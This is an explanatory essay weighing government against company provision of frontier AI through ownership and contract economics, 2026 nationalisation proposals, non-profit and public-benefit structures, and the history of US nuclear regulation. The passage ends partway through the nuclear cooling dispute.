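# Government or company provision of advanced AI: safety, accountability and innovation

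## What providing advanced AI involves, and who does it now

Providing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means funding, owning, developing, running and delivering it as a service. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, provide nearly all of the most capable systems. Governments pay for research, buy finished services and write some of the rules, and a few run their own laboratories. During 2026, politicians, economists and journalists in several countries proposed that the state take shares in the leading companies, build public rivals to them, or nationalise them (transfer the companies or their assets to state ownership and control). Many of these proposals would move only part of the work from companies to governments. Opponents replied that the state should regulate the industry but leave development to others, or that it should not intervene at all.

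### Models, weights and computing power

A model is the trained core of an AI product, software that has learned patterns from a very large body of text, images or other data and applies them to new requests. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so much of the argument about control is about who has the weights. Computing power, or compute, means specialised chips and the software and data centres that support them. Developers need it both to train a model and to answer each request. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Customers reach other models over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability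 of its time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers, which takes less compute but a lot of human labour. They then build a system around the model. For example, ChatGPT adds a chat window, web access and other components to GPT-5. Finally, they deploy the system, watch how people use it and update it. The report estimates that the resources needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that different organisations sometimes handle different stages, and that some developers train on their own compute while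 others rent it.

### Seven functions

Those stages describe the engineering. A comparison of governments with companies has to take in money and authority as well, which gives seven functions:

- Funding: paying for chips, electricity, data and staff, whether from investors, customers or a public budget.
- Ownership: holding title to the organisation and its weights, and with it the right to decide whatever law and contract leave open.
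- Training: turning data and compute into a model, from pre-training through post-training.
- Hosting: running the finished model in data centres and guarding the weights there.
- Delivery: making a usable product, setting its price and terms, and dealing with the people who use it.
- The release decision: settling whether, when and to whom a model becomes available.
- Oversight: checking the rest from outside, with some power to demand information or order a change. An independent regulator does this in its strictest form, since it has power over an operator but neither owns the operator nor has the task of promoting it.

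One organisation need not perform all of these tasks, and in practice none does. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimates in its chapter on the economy that Chinese government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The funding was public, but the developers mostly remained companies. A public laboratory can also host its AI on machines rented from a commercial cloud provider.

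### From government agency to ordinary company

A government agency has public employees and a budget approved by the legislature. A state-owned enterprise has its own management and sells what it produces. The precedent in Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that generates and sells electricity in the American South. Congress created it after rejecting Henry Ford's bid for the government's dam and factories at Muscle Shoals. Kim describes calls for similar public involvement in computing capacity, electricity and data infrastructure, and in AI models for a few sensitive fields such as national defence.

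Under a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement, the state owns a facility and a company or university runs it under contract. Most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories work this way. A regulated utility usually has private or local owners, but a regulator controls its prices and can require it to serve everyone. A contractor is a private firm that builds what the state orders. An ordinary company chooses its own products and customers, subject to general law.

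A single developer could also take two of these forms at once. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose splitting both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, in half. Product innovation would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the data centres would become something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and strict rules on fees. The proposal applies only if the companies fail financially, which looks some way off for Anthropic at least. The company sold 980 million shares in November 2026 at $83 each, above the range it had expected, according to Goble in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*, a personal newsletter hostile to public ownership.

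A government can increase its control over AI companies without taking ownership, a process called soft nationalisation. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review in June 2026, predicts that the United States will do this in steps. The government would first learn what companies are doing through reporting requirements and model tests, then attach conditions to certain training runs and releases. Next, it would draw the companies into classified work and claim priority on their capacity. It would consider formal seizure only if these steps failed or a crisis intervened. The article says China has less need to take over its private developers because it already steers them through procurement, model registration and the allocation of compute.

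The table below compares four arrangements. The last, a single project, is a government-led effort that replaces or absorbs a country's rival frontier developers. No such project exists, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a "US National Project" of this type. The table's entries for a single project are a plausible reading of the idea.

| Function | Frontier company today | Public laboratory | Defence contractor | Hypothetical single project |
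|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Investors, lenders and customers | Taxpayers, through a research budget | Defence ministry by contract, plus the firm's own investors | National treasury |
| Ownership | Private or stock-market shareholders | The state or a public university | Shareholders; the ministry may own what it paid for | The state, or companies under its direction |
| Training | The company's staff | Public researchers | The contractor, or another firm whose model it builds in | A merged national team |
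| Hosting | Its own data centres or a cloud provider's | A public supercomputing centre or rented cloud | Secure government or approved commercial sites | Guarded sites under government control |
| Delivery | The company, by app or API | The laboratory, or anyone who downloads open weights | The contractor, to military users | Government agencies first, others by permission |
| Release decision | The company, under growing government pressure | The laboratory's directors, within their mandate | The firm decides what to offer, the ministry what to use | The government's leadership |
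| Oversight | Regulators, courts and voluntary government testing | Sponsoring ministry, auditors and legislature | Contracting officials and legislature | Legislature, courts and inspectors of the same state |

Project Maven, an American military AI programme, is a real example of the contractor column. *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, describes the state as supplying money and some peripheral supervision, while companies had a free hand to develop the system. Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in 2024 through infrastructure that the software firm Palantir had built. The label "state AI" would be accurate for Maven's funding but not for most of the other rows.

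### Who provides frontier AI in late 2026

Companies produce most advanced AI by every available count. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's chapter on research and development, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from academia alone. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12, the Chinese firm Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and Elon Musk's xAI five. The only public institutions among the twenty most productive organisations are universities. Tsinghua in Beijing leads them with four models, at least three of which were joint work, since academia alone produced only one. The counts come from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, selecting models for advances in capability, historical importance or citations. The list is not exhaustive, but industry's share is above 90%, so companies would still have a large majority even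 if the selection contained many errors.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the aggregate performance of AI supercomputers rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The true shift may be larger, since companies publish less about their systems than public owners do. Companies also control access to many models through APIs, which leave both the weights and the terms of use with the provider. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, at 45 of the 95 models.

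Public institutions provide some AI. Schneier and Sanders point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, and to national supercomputing centres in those three countries, Germany and Australia, where the public can run models. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which the Cairo Review's analyst names as conceivable targets of a US government takeover, are all private developers.

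### Why the question became live in 2026

Until early 2026, nationalisation was mostly a topic for AI safety researchers and classified policy discussions. It reached the wider public when Anthropic and the US Department of War clashed over military uses of Claude. Anthropic then withheld a model named Mythos from general release because it was good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review treats this as conceding the main premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That goes a little too far, because a company can accept the premise and still think it can judge each launch better than the government can.

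An executive order in June created a voluntary route for developers to give the federal government access to a model for 30 days before release, but it did not introduce licensing. The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public, saying it knew of a way around the model's safeguards. According to press reports, the warning came from Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, and much of the detail remains classified or in dispute. Still, the developer had judged its model ready, the host had apparently raised the alarm and the government had intervened, with no settled rule about which of them should make the final decision.

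Over the same months, economists, politicians and others proposed or considered public ownership. In May the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the industry, a position that *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) reports and disputes. President Trump took an interest in public stakes in the leading developers, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization". Italy's Five Star Movement asked for state-run AI in September. At the end of October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compared the technology to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs could not be trusted to hold.

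The opposition was just as mixed. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that calls for government control accompany every revolution in communications technology. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans who accept federal stakes in private firms of hypocrisy. Il Foglio reports a claim by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, that OpenAI and Anthropic became more open to government intervention in order to shed legal liabilities and secure their finances. Karp is not a neutral observer, since his company sells software to the same government.

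### Three separate questions

Much of this debate conflates the questions of whether the state or a company provides AI, whether there is one developer or many, and whether anyone regulates the provider. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, several state laboratories could compete, a strict regulator could oversee a private monopoly, and a government agency could operate with no effective outside check.

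*Taking control* (2023) shows that a plan can limit the number of developers without national ownership. It proposes a multinational consortium that would research advanced AI under international governance and be able to halt development in an emergency, along with a worldwide cap on the compute anyone may use to train a system. The cap is meant to end the race between companies, and it would apply equally to state and private laboratories.

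Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, compare their National Project with a "Light-Touch" world close to the present one. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the project and high under light-touch development. They rate the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian or otherwise harmful order as high under the project and middling under light-touch development. They rate the risk of losing control over the AI itself as high in both. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt to frontier development. The two scenarios also differ in the number of developers and the degree of state control, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ownership. The advantages they credit to the project, central safeguards and less spread of dangerous capabilities, seem to result at least as much from having a single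 developer as from public ownership.

Khanna separates ownership from regulation when he says that the state would do better as referee than as main player. Thierer, in describing his opponents, puts central management and government ownership on a single scale, which makes it easy to reject both with one argument. Il Foglio points out that the Italian proposal also confuses state provision with technological sovereignty. Private Italian or European firms could in theory also keep data under Italian governance and systems open to verification.

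### What to look for: safety, accountability and innovation

Safety means that a system seldom causes serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or theft of its weights. It can be judged by the record of serious incidents relative to how widely the system is used. A short record may reflect poor reporting, so it matters who has to report. Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice on AI, for example, have committed to documenting serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. A provider's willingness to delay a product is useful secondary evidence. Anthropic showed this willingness again late in the year when it announced that it was holding back its next model to improve safety and security, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*.

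Accountability means that someone outside the provider can demand an explanation and impose consequences. The evidence for it is an actual case in which a court, regulator, legislature or electorate forced disclosure, stopped a release, obtained compensation or removed the people responsible. Openness makes such cases easier to bring, but developers currently offer little of it. By Stanford HAI's count, they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

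Innovation means new or better capability that reaches people who can use it, including the same capability at a lower price. It can be judged by how long a provider takes to match the best system available and what its users then pay. Counting models would be simpler but misleading, because the number of notable models fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025 while the compute behind them kept rising. A gain in safety, accountability or innovation does not guarantee a gain in the other two. Anthropic lowered the risk of misuse when it kept Mythos from the general public, but it also denied most people a new capability, and it made the decision on its own judgement.

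## How ownership changes the incentive to be safe, cheap and inventive

A government that wants safe AI could buy it from a company and write its safety requirements into the contract. If the contract covered every situation in advance, ownership would not matter, because the government could reach any goal, economic or otherwise, without owning the supplier. Hart (2003) makes this point about privatisation in general in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*. Real contracts leave gaps, and economists call the owner's right to fill them residual control. Managers' incentives to save money, protect quality or try something new depend on who holds this right.

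*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) is the source of the standard model of the choice between government and company provision. Its main case is a prison, which a government can run with its own warden or hand to a contractor. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny add that the contract can also represent a regulator's rules for a private company, which brings the model closer to AI, where most customers are not governments.

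### Bargaining over ideas

A manager runs the facility, and an official represents the public. They agree on a basic service at a fixed price, which is a fee if the manager owns the facility and a wage if the government does. The manager then puts effort e into finding ways to cut costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort on quality raises it by β(i), net of any extra running costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. Both can see what the manager's ideas do, but neither could prove it in court, so they cannot write the ideas into the contract.

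c′, b′ and β′ are the effects of one more unit of effort on c, b and β. More effort is worthwhile for society as long as it yields more than the one unit it costs, so effort is at its efficient levels when c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1.

A private owner can adopt a cost-cutting idea without asking anyone. He keeps all the savings while the public bears all the loss of quality, so he puts effort into cutting costs until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of cost (c′ = 1). To be paid for a quality improvement, he has to negotiate with the government, because the contract price is fixed. The model assumes that the two sides split the gain from the improvement, β, equally. The owner therefore stops investing in quality when his half of the gain from one more unit of effort only equals that unit (β′/2 = 1).

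A public manager needs the official's permission for both kinds of idea. The official counts the damage as well as the saving, so they bargain over the saving minus the damage, c − b. But the government can dismiss the manager and still use part of his idea. It cannot realise a share λ of the idea's value without him, where λ is between 0 and 1. They bargain only over that share, and he gets half of it. His conditions are therefore (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1.

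| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The public manager does too little to cut costs or improve quality, and puts less effort into quality than the private owner unless the manager is irreplaceable (λ = 1). Private provision is always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be higher or lower than under public provision.

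### An example with numbers

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the damage from cost-cutting. Let c = 4√e, b = k√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The number k measures how harmful the cost-cutting is. (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny assume that damage grows at least in proportion to effort, which a square root does not, but the net saving c − b still has the shape the argument needs while k is below 4.)

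The private owner chooses e so that c′ = 2/√e equals 1, which gives e = 4, and chooses i so that half of β′, or 1/√i, equals 1, which gives i = 1. He saves 8, raises quality by 4, lowers it by 2k and spends 5 units of effort, so the total surplus is 7 − 2k. For the public manager, the first condition gives √e = (4 − k)/8 and the second gives i = 0.25, so the surplus is 1.75 + 7(4 − k)²/64.

| | e | i | Cost saved | Change in quality | Surplus |
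|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, efficient | 2.25 | 4 | 6.00 | +6.50 | 6.25 |
| k = 1, private | 4 | 1 | 8.00 | +2.00 | 5.00 |
| k = 1, public | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.50 | +1.63 | 2.73 |
| k = 3, efficient | 0.25 | 4 | 2.00 | +6.50 | 4.25 |
| k = 3, private | 4 | 1 | 8.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| k = 3, public | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +1.63 | 1.86 |

The private owner puts as much effort into cutting costs at k = 3 as at k = 1, because someone else bears the damage, while the public manager almost stops cutting them. From about k = 1.2, quality is lower under private provision, but the savings more than make up for this until about k = 2.5, above which public provision is better overall. Showing that a company's service is worse is therefore not enough to show that the government should provide it.

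The flip also depends on how hard the public manager is to replace (λ). If the manager is irreplaceable, the flip comes much earlier, at about k = 1.33. A public AI laboratory would be closer to this case the more its successors needed the original researchers, rather than just the code and weights they left behind.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot for AI. The first is that no cost cut does more harm than it saves, although Hart and colleagues say that such cuts could easily be analysed. A developer that skips a safeguard might save a few million dollars and make possible a theft or an attack that costs far more, so the excluded case may be the important one, and including it would strengthen the argument for public ownership. The second assumption is that the official can see the damage even though a court cannot. An official who knows much less than the developer may approve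 a harmful saving, and then the government's veto achieves little. Sometimes even the developer does not know what a skipped test would have found.

### What prison contracts left open

American prison contracts can be very detailed. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons when Hart and colleagues wrote, 38 of them mandatory for accreditation. The food standards set the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals. More often, the standards required a prison to have a written policy without specifying its content. Guards could use force only as a last resort, but they had to judge when no alternative remained. New officers needed 120 hours of training in their first year, but there were few requirements for the quality of the training or the officers.

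Private prison contractors could save on staff without breaking their contracts. Private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mainly because they paid lower wages. When the state of Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones, it counted 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months in the private prison, against 21 and 51 in the public ones. The private prison also reported 30 uses of force, against four and six. Tennessee still rated all three very highly and suggested that they might have recorded incidents differently. Three prisons are also far too few to isolate the effect of ownership.

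ESMOR, a private contractor, won an immigration detention contract in New Jersey with a low bid. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR could meet that requirement with former warehouse guards. ESMOR also broke explicit training requirements, and the immigration service did not do what it could to enforce them. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

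Hart and colleagues conclude that the theoretical case against private prisons is plausible, and strongest for maximum-security prisons. They judge that the damage from cost-cutting is about as large as the savings, and that prisons have little room for innovation in quality. The second judgement clearly does not apply to AI.

### Which AI safety tasks a contract can cover

Like the prison standards, AI safety work can be divided into what an outsider can verify and what is left to whoever runs the laboratory.

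| Task | What an outsider can verify | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Whether the agreed tests ran, and the scores | Which unlisted dangers to look for, and how hard |
| Incident reports | Whether a report arrived on time | Whether a puzzling event was an incident |
| Guarding weights | Access records and staff checks | How seriously to take a hint of intrusion |
| Alignment (making a model pursue what people intend) | Money and staff assigned to it | Whether the work tackles the hard problems |
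| Release | Whether the right people signed | Whether an ambiguous warning justifies delay |

A company has little to gain from neglecting the items in the middle column if someone checks them and the penalties are serious, but it can save time and money by neglecting those in the right-hand column without breaking any rule. The dispute over Fable 5 belongs in the right-hand column, because a rule requiring developers to test safeguards would not have settled whether the government or Anthropic was right about the flaw.

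Stricter rules on measurable tasks can worsen performance on tasks that are hard to measure. Hart and colleagues cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for one objective can lead people to neglect another. A laboratory that must pass a fixed set of tests may move its best people from open-ended alignment research to those tests. The division in the table is not permanent, however. If researchers learn to measure alignment reliably, a contract could require it, and much of the case for public ownership on these grounds would disappear.

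Hart and colleagues favour private arms makers because a ministry can test weapons against precise requirements and new designs are so valuable. But they think the government should run the armed forces. A private owner of nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid a huge sum. A general might try the same thing, but the government could dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for a private owner to clearly breach the contract, and by then it might be too late.

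AI has features of both cases. A ministry can test a flaw-finding model on software flaws it already knows about, much as it would test a missile. A model that runs a large part of the state's daily work would give its owner bargaining power closer to an army's. On a related problem, Hart and colleagues argue that a government with a private foreign service would have to pay the contractor each time it changed its mind, because nobody can write a contract that covers every policy the government may want. The clash between Anthropic and the Department of War over the uses of Claude suggests that military AI can have the same problem.

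Legal title to a building or data centre may matter less than the right to run it. A company that buys the right to operate a government's prison for some years holds residual control for those years, and Hart and colleagues treat it as the owner. A government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory could therefore have the incentives of either public or private ownership, depending on whether the contractor can change procedures on its own or needs an official's approval.

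Incentives also depend on whether the same firm builds and operates. In Hart's model of public-private partnerships, a builder with a separate construction contract has no reason to make a prison easier to run, because someone else will pay the running costs. A builder who will also operate the prison has that reason, but also gains from design choices that save money and lower quality. A joint contract works better when the government can specify the service well but not the building, and separate contracts work better in the opposite case. For AI, the building corresponds roughly to the trained model and the service to hosting and delivery. A buyer can measure response times and outages more easily than it can specify what training should produce. This favours a joint contract for routine uses, but not where the service's safety is hard to measure.

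### Competition, reputation and politics

In 1998, Andrei Shleifer went further than the model he had helped to build. According to Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, he questioned whether any case for state ownership remains once governments, even those with social goals, make full use of contracts.

Competition is the main reason to doubt the case for government ownership. If customers can judge quality and many firms offer every level of it, a firm that lowers quality must also lower its price. The private owner then bears the cost of the damage to quality and chooses the efficient amount of effort. Hart and colleagues think this makes the case for private provision strong for schools funded by public vouchers, but weaker for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has withheld care to save money.

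AI users quickly notice when a model writes bad code and can switch to another, but they cannot see how well a company guards its model weights. Even a fully informed customer has little reason to pay more for the safety of strangers. Competition therefore pushes companies towards usefulness and low prices much more reliably than towards preventing harm to others. In theoretical models of an AI race, it can even reward the developer who skips precautions.

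Reputation can protect quality that no contract covers, if failures are visible and the company survives long enough to lose business over them. This should work well for frequent, small failures such as invented facts or outages. It works much less well for rare disasters, because a company can have an excellent reputation until the first one happens.

Politicians may also have aims other than the public interest. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician prefers to privatise, because a buyer who expects a profitable long-term contract will pay a bribe for it, while a future prison warden whom the government can still replace will not. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs instead keeps too much in public hands. A public AI laboratory would create jobs and data-centre sites to distribute, while an exclusive contract would be valuable enough to attract bribes. Perotti (2003)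 attributes the serious risks of some privatisations to private interests capturing the public process, so selling a state firm does not remove political influence.

Theory doesn't establish whether public or private ownership is better in general. *Public versus Private Ownership*, a review of the debate, found that theoretical work was more ambiguous about the merits of private ownership than empirical work was. Evidence is also needed to determine whether public operators follow safety rules better than companies do, because the model can't show this.

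### Ownership by whoever values the result most

In the 1997 model, the manager cares about quality only when it affects his income. Besley and Ghatak drop this assumption and arrive at a different rule. If a project is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's, the party that values it most should own it. This holds even if the other party does all the investing.

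They illustrate this with a school that a government can improve at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that works with the children. If the government owns the school, it will keep the improvement whatever the charity does, so the charity gets its 5 without paying. The government foresees a loss of 1 and does not invest. If the charity owns the school but needs the government's continued help to get any benefit from the improvement, both get nothing unless they agree. The two therefore split the total benefit of 6 equally, and the government invests because it receives 3 for an outlay of 2.

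Preventing an AI disaster is a public good in this sense. A government that represents everyone at risk should value it more than a company that would bear only part of the damage, so the rule favours public ownership, or at least an owner with a strong interest in safety. But under Besley and Ghatak's exception, a profit-seeking firm that places no value on the project itself should still own it if the firm's investment is sufficiently more important than the other party's. Frontier AI companies have a good claim to this exception at present because they have most of the expertise and computing power.

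The rule can also fail when the parties want different things from the project. Besley and Ghatak give the example of a school whose owner can make it religious or secular. If the parties disagree enough, ownership by the more committed one may no longer be best, because it discourages the other from contributing. Governments and AI companies have already fallen out over military use, and they could disagree even more deeply about what values to build into a model. A government may also care less about safety than its citizens do, or care very little about harm abroad.

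Another assumption is that ownership does not change after the investment. If the parties could freely transfer it afterwards, the original choice of owner would make no difference to incentives. A credible threat of nationalisation creates a similar problem, because a company that expects the state to take over its best work has less reason to invest in it, even if the takeover never happens.

### Probity and soft budgets

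Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, doubts that incentives to invest are the right test for every public task. He focuses on "sovereign transactions", such as foreign affairs, which carry what he calls hazards of probity. Mahoney, in *The societal challenge of the interplay of probity hazards*, describes these hazards as situations where some people are extremely vulnerable and adequate safeguards are hard to build. Williamson concludes that no private firm, even a regulated one, can reproduce a public bureau for such work. *Williamson (1999)* (2010), a set of online notes on the article, lists the remedies as weak financial incentives, careful adherence to protocol and stable employment.

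Weak incentives are a drawback in the 1997 model, but here they are part of the protection, because an official who gains nothing from a faster launch has less reason to hide bad news about it. This argument is strongest for AI that prepares military orders or intelligence assessments, and it barely applies to a coding assistant. It is also mostly theoretical. Dagdeviren and Robertson applied Williamson's wider theory to water and sanitation and found very little historical or contemporary support for it there. Water supply differs from foreign policy, but their result is a reason to be careful about extending the theory from one public service to another.

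The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified a different weakness of public provision in the state enterprises of socialist economies. An organisation has what he called a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else, usually the state, to cover its losses. The public manager in the 1997 model already gains little from saving money, and with a soft budget he also loses little by wasting it. A public AI laboratory could keep paying for a failed model for years because cancelling it would embarrass a minister.

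The effect on safety is less clear. A laboratory that cannot go bankrupt does not need to skip tests to survive, and overspending sometimes improves quality. Hart and colleagues suggest that some European state airlines may have provided better service than was worth paying for. But an organisation with a secure budget may also have less to fear from a serious accident.

Private companies can also have soft budgets if investors believe the government will not let them fail. If Palantir's chief executive is right that OpenAI and Anthropic look to the government to secure their finances, the result could be worse than either purely public or purely private ownership in the model, because the owners would keep the savings from cutting corners while taxpayers shared the companies' losses as well as the damage.

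### Non-profits and public benefit corporations

A company can also weaken its own profit motive without state ownership. In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that a selfish founder might choose a non-profit, whose controllers may not distribute its profits to themselves, to reassure customers who pay before they discover the quality. The founder can enjoy extra money only indirectly, through things like better offices or shorter days, which are worth less to him than cash. He therefore has less to gain from secretly lowering quality.

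Suppose that the next unit of quality costs q dollars once quality has reached q, and that a founder's conscience and reputation make each unit worth one dollar to him. A founder who can keep the profits stops at q = 1. A non-profit founder who values a dollar of office comforts at 50 cents gives up only 50 cents of enjoyment for each dollar spent on quality, so he goes on to q = 2. The same logic reassures donors and employees. Similarly, in Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, a founder who gives up the right to distribute profits attracts larger contributions. Glaeser, writing alone, gives more weight to tax privileges, which he considers central to many non-profits.

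A non-profit's promise depends on the ban on taking out profits. Glaeser and Shleifer note that it fails if the founder can collect the money, then convert the organisation to a for-profit and keep the gains. American law restricts this, though some abuses occur. Glaeser and Shleifer also expect very profitable firms to avoid non-profit status, because people can enjoy only so much money as perquisites.

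OpenAI's history fits this prediction fairly well. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 added a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint directors. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The company can still pay dividends, and its shares can still rise in value.

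The mechanism that Glaeser and Shleifer describe is therefore largely missing from both companies. Investors and employees with shares gain from each dollar saved, whatever the company's legal form. Public benefit status may give directors more freedom to accept a costly delay, but it does not remove the reward for avoiding one. Founders who care about safety could make a difference. Besley and Ghatak find that a private owner who values quality does less harm when cutting costs, which weakens the case for government ownership. But this effect depends on the people in charge, who can change their minds or leave.

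Control by people without a financial stake is a stronger safeguard. OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee that can halt a release, a role similar to that of the official in the 1997 model whose approval the manager needs. Like that official, the committee can object only to dangers it knows about. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, to choose a growing part of its board. Replacing directors takes much longer than vetoing a launch, so the trust is better placed to influence the company's general direction than to stop a particular model.

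## Nuclear power: what happened when one body owned, promoted and regulated

Governments and companies have both run nuclear reactors since the 1950s, some with independent regulators and others without, so nuclear power is one of the longest practical tests of how ownership affects safety. The American record is especially useful because for twenty years one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), owned the fuel and the main laboratories, promoted the industry and decided which reactors were safe enough to run.

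### From state monopoly to private reactors

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. The law allowed no private commercial use and kept most technical data secret. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the Cold War first justified the monopoly and then led Congress to end it. Forecasts in the early 1950s showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a working industry first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore let companies own reactors and made a commercial industry a national goal. It left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

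Companies were cautious. The AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories, subsidize their own research and give them free use of government fuel for seven years if they paid to build and run the plants. Many Democrats in Congress thought this was too slow and wanted the government to build reactors itself. A 1956 bill ordering six pilot plants failed narrowly, and the threat of another remained. The AEC's leaders preferred private development, so they needed private projects to show Congress.

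One such project was a fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more fuel than it consumed. A group of utilities wanted to build it on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported in 1956 that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. The finished reactor, Fermi 1, partly melted in 1966 when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, although little radioactivity escaped.

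The other obstacle was liability. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get but much less than a major accident might cost. General Electric warned that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined total. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry unlimited government cover.

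In terms of the 1997 model by Hart and his colleagues, the Act made the public bear part of the damage caused by a private owner's decisions. But Anderson also used the Act to make the expert panel permanent, its reports public and licensing hearings compulsory. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them to get the insurance.

### The emergency cooling dispute

By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors far larger than any in operation. The AEC issued construction permits for 28 plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts between 1963 and 1969, although operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. From 1965 to 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

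Size mattered because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt. In a big reactor, the molten fuel might then break through the containment building, the shell supposed to keep radioactivity in. An emergency core cooling system was meant to flood the fuel with water within a minute or so. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that containment might not hold. The public's protection then depended heavily on the cooling system, which engineers had designed almost entirely from simplified computer calculations.

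In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tried the emergency cooling system on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with about twelve feet for a real core. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break as the original coolant. The tests showed that the computer programs used to design real systems could be badly wrong, though the model was too crude to prove that those systems would fail.

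The results came when utilities and Congress wanted faster licensing and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld information even from the congressional committee that supervised it. In June 1971, after a hurried review, it issued interim criteria for cooling systems.

Accounts differ on how strict the criteria were. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a 1970s account sympathetic to the critics and later put online by Princeton University, says that every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could meet them. Walker and Wellock say that some plants would have had to lower their peak temperatures, and therefore their power.

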